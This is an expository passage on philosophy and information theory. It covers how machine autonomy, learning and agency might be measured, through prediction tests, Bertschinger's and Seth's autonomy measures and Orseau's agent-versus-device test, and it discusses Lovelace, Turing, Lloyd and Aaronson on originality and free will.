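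The test also detects more than learning. Two of Hadley's automata that drink on every other coin will behave differently if one has received three coins and the other four. Räz calls history-dependence necessary for learning but not sufficient. A stricter test for learning could vary only the results of a machine's earlier decisions, or the examples it has seen, and keep the rest of its history the same. Ada and Ben pass this test because only their rewards differ. The automata fail it because the crowd's applause doesn't affect what they do.

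Whether experience shaped a decision also depends on which machines are being compared. A robot fresh from the factory has a value of 0 for the left-hand lift, so it would go right, just as Ben does. Ben's experience explains why he went right when Ada went left, but he would also have gone right without any experience. I don't think this is a serious objection, because we often have to specify a comparison when we ask what made a difference. Here the comparison could be with a new machine or with one that had some other specified history.

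The chalk-marking robot is a harder case. If two of these robots have different histories but face the same doors with the same crosses, they will make the same choices, so the comparison suggests that experience had no effect. Yet the crosses are there because one of the robots learned which doors were locked. The easiest solution is to count marks as part of the machine if it made them for its own later use.

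### Failed predictions as evidence

Even if a failed prediction doesn't prove that a machine has learned, it can make it more likely that it has. For example, suppose a warehouse has 100 machines that have learned and 100 that haven't, and an engineer who can see only part of each machine's state makes one prediction about each. If she is wrong about 60 of the learners and 20 of the others, a machine she got wrong has a 75% chance of being a learner, up from 50% before the prediction.

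Of her 80 failures, 60 involve learners. If she picks a machine at random and her prediction fails, the probability that it has learned therefore rises from 50% to 75%:

*P(learned | failure) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75*

A correct prediction is also evidence. It lowers the probability that the machine is a learner to one in three, because she predicts correctly for 40 learners and 80 other machines.

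The ratio of the two failure rates, three to one here, determines how much a failure should change her mind. If she were wrong equally often about both kinds of machine, a failure would not be evidence either way. This could happen if she guessed without looking at the machines, or if all her failures came from a faulty thermometer. In a casino full of random devices, she might fail to predict 80% of the machines that haven't learned. A failure would then be evidence against learning, and would lower the probability that the machine had learned from 50% to about 43%.

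How common learners are also matters. If only one machine in 100 has learned, a failed prediction at the original failure rates raises the probability that this machine has learned from 1% to just under 3%. The failure is still evidence of learning, but it is too weak for her to conclude that the machine had learned.

Other information can make a failed prediction irrelevant to whether a machine has learned. If the drawings show that the machine can't change its stored values or its rules, she knows that it hasn't learned, however often it surprises her. If she has watched it learn, she already knows that it did, with or without a failed prediction.

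More failed predictions don't necessarily add much evidence of learning, because failures with the same machine usually have a common cause. A thermostat with a radioactive counter will keep surprising an observer for as long as she watches it, and her hundredth failure is no better a sign of learning than her tenth. Two independent failures would raise the probability of learning from 50% to 90%, because each would triple the odds.

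The pattern of an engineer's failed predictions is more informative. If she has only the drawings of the learning thermostat, she goes wrong in rooms between 20 and 21.75 degrees, always predicting too little heating. With the thermostat that skips cycles, her mistakes are scattered across all cold rooms. She can also look at the machine's past inputs, as Ashby advised. If those inputs let her predict decisions she previously got wrong, the machine or its surroundings have probably kept some trace of the inputs. To find out whether that trace is learning or just a count of coins, she would have to change how the machine's earlier decisions turned out and see whether it behaves differently.

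## Measuring autonomy by what a system's own state predicts

Under the prediction test, predictability is a mark of automatic decisions. Several researchers in artificial life have, by contrast, proposed measures on which a system is more autonomous the more its own state helps to predict its next state, beyond what can be predicted from the environment. Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost (2008) made an early proposal of this kind in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective* and called it tentative.

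### Uncertainty in bits

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured uncertainty by *entropy*. If a variable *S* takes each value *sᵢ* with probability *P(sᵢ)*, its entropy in bits is

*H(S) = −Σ P(sᵢ) log₂ P(sᵢ)*

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has none. The thermostat that skips one cold cycle in ten at random has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because predicting that it will heat in a cold cycle is usually right.

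*Conditional entropy*, *H(R | S)*, is the uncertainty about *R* that remains, on average, for someone who knows *S*. *Mutual information* is how much knowing *S* reduces it:

*I(R; S) = H(R) − H(R | S)*

Suppose someone draws one card at random from four cards numbered 1 to 4. You are 2 bits uncertain about which card it is. If she tells you that the number is odd, two cards remain possible and you are 1 bit uncertain, so the hint gave you 1 bit of information.

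*Conditional mutual information* is what *S* adds for someone who already knows a third variable, *E*:

*I(R; S | E) = H(R | E) − H(R | S, E)*

Hearing for a second time that the card is odd adds 0 bits. In the same way, a machine's internal state and environment screen off its history from its action when the history adds 0 bits about the action for an engineer who already knows the state and environment.

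In its simplest form, Bertschinger and colleagues' measure applies this to a system's present state *S*, its present environment *E* and its next state *S′*:

*A = I(S′; S | E) = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E)*

A system scores highly if its next state is hard to predict from the environment alone and easy to predict once you also know its present state.

### Three one-bit machines

Three hypothetical machines each have an internal state of one bit, *S*. Each second the environment supplies another bit, *E*. The two bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first machine copies the environment, so its next state is *S′ = E*. The second ignores both bits and tosses a fair coin. The third machine's next state is 1 if *S* and *E* differ and 0 if they match, an operation called "exclusive or", or XOR. A lamp with a push-button works this way, because a press changes whether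 it is on and otherwise it stays as it was.

| Machine | Uncertainty if you know *E* | Uncertainty if you know *S* and *E* | *A* | Prediction test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copier | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | Automatic |
| Coin tosser | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | Autonomous |
| Push-button lamp (XOR) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Automatic |

Someone who hears the button click but doesn't know whether the lamp was on before can only guess whether it is on now. Knowing the lamp's previous state removes that uncertainty, so its score is 1 bit, the maximum for a one-bit machine, even though an engineer can predict the lamp perfectly.

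The measure avoids the prediction test's mistake about the coin tosser, since randomness adds nothing to the score. It also doesn't depend on learning, because none of these machines learns. But a push-button lamp gets the maximum score for autonomy, which is strange.

The explanation is that the lamp's bit doesn't belong to the lamp alone. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, point out that one can divide up what state and environment jointly predict in two ways:

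*I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S | E)*

*I(S′; S, E) = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E | S)*

The first equation attributes to the environment whatever the environment can predict by itself, and attributes the remainder to the system. The second does the reverse. For the push-button lamp, both come out as 1 = 0 + 1. Neither the lamp's current state nor the button alone predicts anything about the lamp's next state, but together they predict it completely, so each equation attributes the whole bit to the remainder. Krakauer and colleagues call this relationship synergistic and give XOR as the standard example.

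In an earlier working paper, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues said that the measure works well when the system can't influence its environment. The published version adds that the environment mustn't interact synergistically with the system, which excludes the lamp. A machine that ignores the button and keeps its bit forever also scores 1, provided it was equally likely to start at 0 or 1. Distinguishing it from the lamp also requires *I(S′; E | S)*, the information the environment adds about the next state when the current state is already known. This is 1 bit for the lamp and 0 for the machine.

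Without uncertainty there is no information to measure, so if a fixed thermostat's threshold is always 20 degrees, the threshold adds nothing to its score. In a warehouse where half the fixed thermostats were set to 18 and half to 22, the threshold would add 1 bit. The same machine can therefore have different scores, depending on the range of situations considered.

### How much of the environment's past to count

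Bertschinger and colleagues condition on the history of the environment, which can be longer than one step. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, writes the longer form as

*Aₘ = H(Sₜ | Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ) − H(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ)*

The observer now knows the last *m* states of the environment, and *A₁* is the simple form.

The choice of *m* can change the result. Suppose a machine stores the last two bits it received. If an observer knows only the latest bit, the machine's own state supplies the older one, so *A₁* is 1 bit. If the observer knows both inputs, *A₂* is 0, which seems right, since the machine is only a copier with a longer delay. The push-button lamp still scores 1 however large *m* is, because a list of the last hundred presses doesn't tell you whether the lamp is on now unless you know whether it was on before them.

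Learning counts less towards autonomy when the measure includes a longer history. Suppose that the occupants set the learning thermostat's dial every evening. Each setting halves the effect of the starting threshold, so an observer who knows the last ten settings gains almost no extra information by looking inside. The learned threshold therefore counts towards the thermostat's autonomy when *m* is 1, but hardly at all when *m* is 10. Comparing two otherwise identical thermostats with different dial histories would still show that experience made a difference.

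This is nearly the reverse of Russell and Norvig's criterion, on which an agent becomes more autonomous as experience replaces its designer's knowledge. For Bertschinger and colleagues, outside factors should not control an autonomous system, and on that view a learned threshold is just a delayed effect of the occupants. Albantakis accepts the intuition but thinks it goes too far. She warns that with a large enough *m*, the measure may capture only random noise inside the system. She also argues that memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings, so a measure of autonomy shouldn't discount memory altogether. Bertschinger's own summary of the work (2009) reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

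### When a machine acts on its surroundings

The measure has a different problem when the machine influences its environment. Suppose a box keeps one bit forever and shows it on an indicator light, and an observer counts the light as the environment. The box alone determines its next state, but anyone who sees the light already knows the bit, so *A* is 0. For systems that fully control their surroundings, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore ignore the environment and use *A\* = I(S′; S)*, which gives this box 1 bit.

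A second box has no memory and copies a light that stays constant. The observer's records of the two boxes are identical, either all zeros or all ones, so no calculation from the records can show which box determines its own state. An experimenter could find out by switching the light, because only the second box would change with it. Bertschinger and colleagues use this principle to define a causal version of their measure, for cases where someone knows how the system and environment affect each other. The causal version doesn't help with the push-button lamp, because there the system and environment are jointly the cause.

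### Where the system ends

So far we have assumed that we know where the system ends and the rest of the world begins. Bertschinger and colleagues came to doubt this "seemingly innocent" distinction, and the copier shows why. Suppose its input comes from a coin that someone tosses every second. The copier by itself scores 0. If we count the coin as part of the system, the present toss determines the copier's next bit, so the system's present state carries 1 bit of information about its next state, and the score rises to 1 even though the machinery hasn't changed.

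Krakauer and colleagues show that, in general, moving something from the environment into the system can raise *A* and *A\** but never lower them. Maximising either would therefore mean counting the whole world as one system.

They wanted to use the measures to find biological individuals without assuming in advance that these are organisms. They suggest enlarging a candidate system as long as its autonomy rises and the information flowing in from outside, *I(S′; E | S)*, falls. The second condition is essential. If you enlarge a thermostat's system to include an unrelated lamp that nobody ever switches on or off, autonomy can rise, because the lamp's current state predicts its future state. But the thermostat still depends on the dial as much as before, so there is no reason to call the pair one individual.

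*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026), which deals with patterns in cellular automata (grids of cells that all follow one rule), notes that two exact copies cannot be told apart by their content. It again uses intervention to distinguish them. By this test, two thermostats with the same threshold are separate machines if turning the dial on one does not change the other's setting.

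### Seth's forecasting measure

The neuroscientist Anil Seth used the same idea to build a measure from a statistical method that started in economics. One series of numbers *Granger-causes* another if its past improves forecasts of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. Researchers usually test whether an outside series improves the forecast. In *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, Seth (2007) instead tested whether a system's own past improves forecasts of that system beyond what the past of a set of external variables allows. He called this measure *G-autonomy*.

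To calculate it, an analyst fits two linear equations to the data. One forecasts the system's next value from the external variables' past only. The other also uses the system's own past. The score compares the variance of their errors:

*G = ln(error variance without own past / error variance with own past)*

If forecasts of a robot's speed have an error variance of 4 without its own past and 1 with it, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. If its past doesn't improve the forecasts, the two variances are equal and the score is 0.

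When all the variables follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve in several dimensions), *G* is twice *Aₘ* if both use the same histories and natural logarithms. This follows from the same reasoning that relates Granger causality to *transfer entropy*, a conditional mutual information between one series' past and another's future. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth) shows that the two measures match for such data. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (Barrett, Barnett and Seth, 2010) explains that they differ only by a factor of 2.

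The two measures can disagree completely on other data. In the push-button lamp, the next state has no correlation with either the present state or the button, so the best linear forecast is always 0.5. Adding the lamp's own past leaves the error variance at 0.25, so its G-autonomy is 0, whereas its *A* is the maximum of 1 bit. G-autonomy is the cruder measure but arguably gives the more sensible result here. It does so only by accident, because a linear equation would also miss a more interesting interaction of the same form.

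*Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) applies the measure to a simulation of predation and finds that evolutionary adaptation increases autonomy. The formula would give the same score to an agent that had learned the evolved agents' habits through practice or been programmed with them.

The analyst separates the system from its environment by choosing the external variables, and she can easily leave one out. For example, a street lamp that switches on at dusk responds only to daylight. If she omits daylight, the lamp looks autonomous because its own past predicts well whether it will be on a minute later. Once she adds daylight, measured closely enough to predict the switch, the lamp's past adds little to the prediction and its autonomy score falls.

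### Ninety-seven evolved automata

Albantakis compared measures like these on machines whose wiring she knew completely. She evolved small networks to steer a simulated agent along a path with turns, each marked with a symbol for left or right. Each network had four or five sensors, three motor outputs and at most four hidden units. Every unit was on or off and followed a deterministic rule, and both the rules and the connections evolved.

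The task had three versions, each with 50 separate runs of evolution. In the easiest, the symbols always had the same meanings. In the second, two symbols had random meanings on each trial, so an agent had to learn and remember them. The third used four such symbols. Albantakis took one agent from the end of each run and kept those that completed every path: all 50 from the easiest version, 31 from the second and 16 from the third. These 97 agents also completed two new paths.

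She calculated *A₄*, using the sensors' last four readings in place of the environment. It was close to 0 for the easiest task and about 1 bit for the other two, and varied little within each task. In the second task, the bit was probably the agent's memory of which symbol meant left. The value may have been no higher in the third because none of its 16 successful agents used both of the sensors that distinguished the four symbols, and two used neither.

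In her causal version, she sets an agent to every possible state equally often and calculates what it would do next, rather than recording which states it passes through. For example, if people type at random on a six-digit keypad lock, the lock spends nearly all its time waiting for the first or second digit. In the causal version, what it does after five correct digits counts as much as what it does after none. The causal scores varied considerably among agents that had all succeeded at the same task.

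Successful agents also differed in whether their units formed loops. In some, the connections between units ran only forwards, though a unit could feed back to itself. Agents with and without loops appeared in all three tasks. One of the measures she tested, *integrated information*, is roughly how much the parts of a system constrain one another in a way that no division into separate parts would preserve. It is zero by definition for networks without loops between units, however well they perform.

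Albantakis concludes that two systems with equivalent behaviour may differ widely in autonomy. The experiment is slightly weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the 97 agents were equally successful but did not behave identically, and she thinks their strategies varied too. But the conclusion also follows from the definition of integrated information. A network with loops and one without could make exactly the same moves in a task, but only the one with loops could have integrated information above zero. Mutual information between sensors and motors, another of her measures, must be the same for any two agents with identical input and output.

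The prediction test would put all 97 in one class, because every unit is deterministic and so every move would be automatic.

The agents' wiring didn't change during their lifetimes, but remembering what a symbol means on this trial could still count as a small amount of learning under a broad definition. If so, *A₄* detected it only because the agent had learned the meaning more than four steps earlier. Albantakis thinks the bit might disappear if she included more past readings. It would probably also disappear if she counted the whole task as the environment instead of just the sensors. The symbols' meaning is part of the task, so an observer who knew the task would learn little from the agent's memory of that meaning.

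### Device or agent

A different way to use prediction is to ask what kind of description predicts a system best. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Dennett's idea that people can explain the same thing mechanically or by its beliefs and goals. They call a system a *device* if it is better described by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an *agent* if it is better described by what it is trying to achieve.

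They compare the two with Bayes' rule, which works out how far evidence should change a probability. Let *D* be the probability of the observed behaviour according to a weighted mixture of device descriptions, and *G* its probability according to a mixture of goal-seekers. If both kinds were equally likely beforehand, then

*P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)*

The demonstration uses a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In a device description, a fixed rule sets the triangle's next move based on its last move and what is in front of it. There are 24 combinations of these two inputs and four possible moves, which gives 4²⁴ possible rules, almost 300 trillion. In an agent description, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and usually takes one of the best steps towards it. Both descriptions allow for occasional mistakes.

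The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better description.

| What the triangle does | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
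| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

For the trip to the magenta balloon, the difference of about 6.85 makes the behaviour roughly 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the other, and the probability that the triangle is an agent comes to 0.999. Neither description helps predict the random triangle's moves, since guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would have scored 138.6, slightly better than both.

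This test doesn't depend on learning, or even on memory. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the part of the go program AlphaGo that proposes a move directly from the position on the board. Described as a device, it is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the description "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. If it keeps nothing from one move to the next, it would score 0 on Bertschinger and colleagues' measure, because the board alone determines its response. The push-button lamp scores 1 on that measure, yet describing it as a device takes one sentence. Thermostats are a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues, since the device description, "heat when it's cold", and the goal description, "keep the room near the set temperature", are about equally simple.

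The result depends on the observer's assumptions as well as the system. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned back and went to a different one. If the observer assumed that agents never change their goals, the device description scored better, with 64.5 against 92.1 for the agent description (lower is better). If she allowed occasional changes, the agent description scored much better than the device description, at 30.3.

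A more general version gives every computable description a prior probability that falls as the description gets longer. But a device description can include a program that works out what a goal-seeker would do, so any agent can also be described as a device, with a limited increase in length. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time. This penalty would not apply to agents' planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a penalty on goals. They don't claim to remove the observer's choices, and they describe the final probability as subjective.

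They also assume a clearly identified system, which hides the experimenter's role in their demonstration. She could make the triangle follow any path she liked, so a triangle that went straight to a balloon may have been pursuing her goal. Similarly, someone who watched only a radio-controlled car and the road would classify the car as an agent if it drove neatly to its garage. If the observer counted the radio signal as one of the car's inputs, the rule "it turns in the direction the signal specifies" would predict every move, and the car would be classified as a device.

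## A designer's surprise as a test of originality and free will

In Orseau and colleagues' test, a system counts as an agent if a description of its goals helps an observer predict its behavior. An older tradition instead looks for signs of a mind in things a machine does that its designer couldn't foresee or can't explain.

The tradition goes back to Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and that it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". People often take this to mean that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do, but Alan Turing pointed out in a footnote to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that she hadn't written "only".

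### Turing's surprises

Turing thought that Lovelace's evidence didn't support the claim that no machine could originate anything, if that was what she meant. The engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that did originate things. If the complaint is that machines never do anything really new, he doubted that people could claim much more, since nobody can be certain that their own original work didn't grow out of what they were taught.

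Turing preferred to answer a third version of Lovelace's objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise", because machines surprised him all the time. He admitted that this was largely his own fault. He calculated hastily, or assumed that the voltage in one place was the same as in another and then forgot that this was an assumption. But he also thought the objection rested on the fallacy that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

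Another of Turing's examples doesn't depend on carelessness. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these results to predict the output for a number they hadn't tried. Turing could presumably have worked out any output from the program, so only people who hadn't seen it would be surprised, like the students with Ashby's box.

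Turing's most interesting case is the learning machine, which would start as a simple program, something like a child's mind, and be educated partly with signals for reward and punishment. He proposed that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He thought this made it strange to say that machines can do only what we know how to order them to do. But he added that the teacher might be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Similarly, a dog trainer can expect a dog to sit without knowing anything about its brain.

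*Taking Turing by Surprise?* calls Turing's reply a bit quick because "surprise" has two meanings. An event can surprise someone because she didn't anticipate it, as the voltage surprised Turing. It can also surprise her by changing how she understands the world or her place in it, and the paper allows that she may have anticipated such an event. An astronomer might know weeks in advance what a computer will print and still have to rethink her subject when she sees what it implies. A failed prediction therefore doesn't measure surprise in this deeper sense.

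### The Lovelace Test

In Turing's test for thinking machines, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, complained that this encourages trickery, since the machines' builders know that they have only fooled the judge. The paper argued that a better test would depend on what the designer can explain.

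The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives three conditions. A machine *A*, designed by a person *H*, passes the Lovelace Test if

- *A* produces an output *o*;
- *o* comes from processes that *A* can repeat, and not from a freak hardware error;
- *H*, or someone with *H*'s knowledge and resources, can't explain how *A* produced *o* by appeal to its architecture, its knowledge base and its core functions.

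In *Thinking Machines?* (2020), a Mind Matters interview, Selmer Bringsjord gives the example of a programmer who types a sonnet into a machine, which then produces it at a suitable point in a conversation. An outsider may be impressed, but the developers know exactly what happened. Bringsjord says the right sort of novel would persuade him that a machine had passed the test, though he would first check that nobody had stored all or part of it in advance.

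Bringsjord and colleagues dismissed Turing's reply to Lovelace that computers surprise us. They argued that this happens because we aren't clever or careful enough, or because the hardware occasionally fails, and that it doesn't show a computer has originated anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people originate something almost every time they have a conversation, because they produce new sentences that suit the circumstances. If that is what origination means, Turing's test already detects it, and whether a computer can do it remains an open question.

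### Failing to explain and failing to predict

The prediction test concerns what an engineer can work out before a machine acts. Robert J. Marks favours the Lovelace Test, which depends on whether the designer can explain the result afterwards. In a book excerpt from Mind Matters, he writes that programs often produce results nobody anticipated, and that what matters is whether the programmer can explain them.

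| | Can explain it afterwards | Can't explain it afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted it | An engineer sees the fixed thermostat heat a cold room | A teacher sees her trained machine give the answer she expected |
| Didn't predict it | Turing finds that he guessed a voltage wrongly | A designer can't account for her machine's novel |

The two tests give different results for the learning thermostat. It surprises an engineer who has only the drawings, but it fails the Lovelace Test because she can explain what it did once she reads the stored threshold.

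There may be no machine that can pass this test. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the objection that anyone with the resources to build a machine could also explain its output, given enough time. According to the objection, this is true even of a machine that learns, because the designer can deduce what data it would have needed. The claim about data is slightly too strong, since different histories can leave a machine in the same state, but the designer needs only the state to explain the output.

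"Enough time" to trace a program could be far longer than a designer's lifetime. If a program runs for an hour at a billion steps a second, a designer who checked one step every second would need about 114,000 years to follow it. The test allows her only the resources she has, so a program that does an hour of tedious arithmetic might pass if she has just a working lifetime to check it. No deterministic program can pass if her time is unlimited.

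The level of detail required in the explanation raises a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no one can explain in complete detail why a long program printed 3.16 rather than 3.17. One can always say roughly that the computer took the input, processed it and gave an answer. But that explanation fits people equally well, so they would fail the test too. To save the test, its supporters would have to name a level of detail at which people and machines differ, and according to the encyclopedia, there is no reason to expect one.

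In his Mind Matters interview, Bringsjord said that the test needed updating because of deep learning (the training of large neural networks), since developers may not understand every detail of the systems they build this way. He would now use an ideal observer with "total command of everything that's gone into this system". If even this observer could not explain what the system did, he said, that would be astonishing.

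Imagining an ideal observer removes the worry about busy or forgetful designers, but it makes the original objection harder to answer. An ideal observer who knows a deterministic program and everything stored in it can follow each step to the output. If she knows only what the builders put in, the learning thermostat will baffle her, but nobody would call that astonishing. Bringsjord compares the observer's position to that of neuroscientists, who have no idea how John Updike's brain produced a page of *The Witches of Eastwick*. But neuroscientists are far from knowing everything about a novelist's brain, and for all anyone knows, an observer who did could explain Updike's writing too.

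Riedl's version of the test does not depend on what the designer knows. A human evaluator asks for a particular kind of work that meets certain constraints, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rules out requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. The machine passes if the evaluator agrees that the result meets the constraints, even if the work is not good.

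Each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another for each new test until the machine fails. Riedl's score is the average of *nᵢ*, the number of the test that the machine first fails with evaluator *i*. He calls this the mean number of challenges passed, but it is one higher. For example, a machine that fails its fourth, sixth and eighth tests with three evaluators scores 6, but it has passed five on average. Riedl wrote in 2014 that no existing story generator could pass. Language models now write stories about talking cats on request, but his test has no pass mark, so an evaluator can always add constraints. A machine's score would not change if an engineer could predict every word of its story.

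### Lloyd's test for free will

Bringsjord and Riedl were interested in creativity. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, is concerned with why people feel that their choices are free, and the person who can't foresee the decision is the one who makes it. He calls anything that makes decisions a *decider* and has it put four questions to itself:

1. Am I a decider? (It is if it takes in what it needs to make a decision, processes it, and issues the decision.)
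2. Do I decide by *recursive reasoning*, meaning any process that a digital computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A decider that answers yes, yes, yes and no is likely to believe that it has free will. Lloyd says that a decider that answers yes to all four questions is lying.

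Lloyd bases this on two mathematical results. The halting problem implies that no general method can determine, for every decider, whether it will reach a decision and what it will decide. But real deciders usually have deadlines. For example, a dog must fight if it hasn't decided to flee by a certain point. Lloyd therefore adapts an argument by the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, in which failing to decide by the deadline counts as a no.

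We can number every decider that meets the deadline and every yes-or-no problem. The first few answers might look like this.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decider 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Decider 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decider 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Contrary decider | No | No | Yes |

Suppose that some method could forecast any answer in the table within the deadline. Someone could use it to build the contrary decider in the last row. On problem 1, this decider forecasts decider 1's answer and gives the opposite. It does the same with decider 2 on problem 2, and so on. Reversing an answer takes hardly any time, so the contrary decider meets the deadline and must have a number too. On the problem with that number, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. Any general forecasting method must therefore sometimes take longer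 than the decider it is forecasting.

Lloyd sometimes draws a stronger conclusion, that predicting a decision takes at least as much effort as making it. The proof doesn't show this, because a method that must be slow for some decisions can be quick for others. For example, at a restaurant in Santa Fe, Lloyd would study the menu for a long time and feel that anything was possible, but his wife knew all along that he would order the half plate of chile rellenos, as he always did.

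The fourth question is ambiguous for the same reason. The proofs show that a decider can't foresee *all* its decisions, but a person can still know that she will refuse a bribe tomorrow. Unpredictability also isn't enough to make something feel free. Few people can tell when they will next hiccup, yet hiccups don't feel like free choices. Lloyd's explanation is more plausible for decisions that require deliberation, because a person learns the result only by deliberating.

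Lloyd says that a decider that passes the test will tend to believe it has free will, but passing doesn't mean that it has free will or is conscious. A thermostat fails because it can't model itself. A phone's operating system seems to meet the criteria, since it makes decisions, can run any program if it has enough memory, and tracks its own use of memory and processing time. A simple automaton could cheat by having the right four answers wired in, but Lloyd thinks it would only hurt itself, because the test is for the decider's own benefit.

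He leaves open whether free will can exist in a deterministic world. People who think it can are able to take his results as justifying a central feature of free will, while those who think it can't may take them to explain an illusion, as *Some considerations on Determinism and Free Will* (2019) does.

Lloyd says a decision remains open to the decider even if a neuroscientist monitoring her brain correctly predicts it first. A machine could therefore pass his test for free will even if an engineer with a faster copy predicted everything it did, although all of its decisions would be automatic under the prediction test.

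### Aaronson and odds that nobody can give

Outside observers do matter in Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Aaronson sets aside the question of what makes a choice someone's own, and defines *Knightian freedom* as a strong kind of physical unpredictability. Economists use "Knightian" for uncertainty that nobody can reliably express as a probability. If a bag holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, you can't predict the colour you'll draw, but you know the odds. If a stranger filled the bag and told you nothing, you have no reliable odds either.

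The stranger's bag isn't free in Aaronson's sense, because someone could look inside. He wants the definition to depend on the best predictions anyone could ever make within the laws of physics and without destroying the system. This avoids the problem that a machine can be unpredictable to one engineer and predictable to another. The definition excludes a radioactive atom, because physicists can give exact odds for its decay. Ideally, he would also exclude the weather. Chaos makes it hard to foresee, but forecasters can give well-calibrated odds, so that it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance.

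Aaronson thinks human brains might qualify if chaotic processes in them amplify tiny details of the universe's initial state that nobody could have known. Quantum mechanics may keep such details hidden because, by the no-cloning theorem, no procedure can exactly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Aaronson is sceptical of this picture himself, and treats it as a model that would be refuted if outsiders could predict people as well as they can predict digital computers with random-number generators.

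Knightian freedom has no particular connection with learning. An engineer can read a digital machine's memory without damaging it, so the learning thermostat is no freer after three evenings of corrections than it was in the factory. Aaronson regards Knightian freedom as necessary for free will, roughly as intelligent behaviour might be necessary for consciousness, but he doesn't claim that it is enough, and it isn't. If an engineer wired one of those unknowable quantum details to the thermostat's switch, nobody could give the odds that it would heat, but the thermostat would work less well and still wouldn't be any more of a free agent.

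### Free acts that anyone could predict

*Compatibilists* believe that free will can exist in a deterministic world. Daniel Dennett, one of the best known, defended this position in *Elbow Room* (1984) and *Freedom Evolves* (2003). One of his examples is Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said, "Here I stand, I can do no other." Dennett argued that Luther was taking full responsibility for what he did, not making an excuse, even though anyone who knew him well might have predicted it.

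Lloyd's lunches are an everyday example of the same thing. His wife could predict his order because she knew what he liked, and he ordered it because he liked it. Her success doesn't mean that someone else chose his lunch. If he had tossed a coin instead, neither of them could have predicted the result, but the toss would have determined his order, rather than Lloyd himself. Lloyd recalls Karl Popper's observation that a key feature of a freely made decision is that it is *not* random.

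Aaronson accepts only part of this reply. He does not object to *weak compatibilism*, the view that Alice can have free will in a universe governed by impersonal mathematical laws. He rejects *strong compatibilism*, the view that she could still have it if someone actually built a machine that predicted all her future choices, or gave their exact probabilities where physics allows nothing better. He asks why, if such a machine existed, we should not admit that we fully understand "what makes this system tick".

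In his example, Alice checks the predictions only afterwards. This matters because she could easily defy a prediction she had already seen, and doing so would not show whether she is free. A lamp that reads a forecast of its own behaviour and does the opposite will also falsify any forecast it is shown, yet an engineer can say exactly how it will respond to each one.

A compatibilist can answer that understanding why someone acts doesn't make the act less free. If the machine correctly predicts that Alice will return a lost wallet because she is honest, the prediction is evidence that she chose to return it. This seems a good answer for single acts, and it shows that a predictable decision needn't be automatic in any sense that excludes choice. The answer is less obviously sufficient if the machine can predict her whole life. Lloyd admits that it would be demoralising for a computer to tell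 him his decision while he was still struggling to make it.

### A machine that surprises only by chance

A designer builds a machine that writes 20-word poems. It chooses each word from a list of 1,000 by counting radioactive decays, with every word equally likely. There are 10⁶⁰ possible poems, so she will almost never predict one correctly.

| Proposal | Does the random poet qualify? |
| --- | --- |
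| Turing's reply, that machines take us by surprise | Yes, every time |
| Lovelace Test | No, if "it drew the words at random" is an explanation |
| Riedl's version | Only by luck |
| Lloyd's questions | No, because it can't model itself |
| Aaronson's Knightian freedom | No, because everyone can know the odds |

The poet's ability to surprise its builder doesn't really count against Turing. He was answering people who said that machines could never surprise us, not proposing surprise as proof of a mind. He thought that intelligent behaviour departs only slightly from the complete discipline of ordinary computation, and not so far as to become random.

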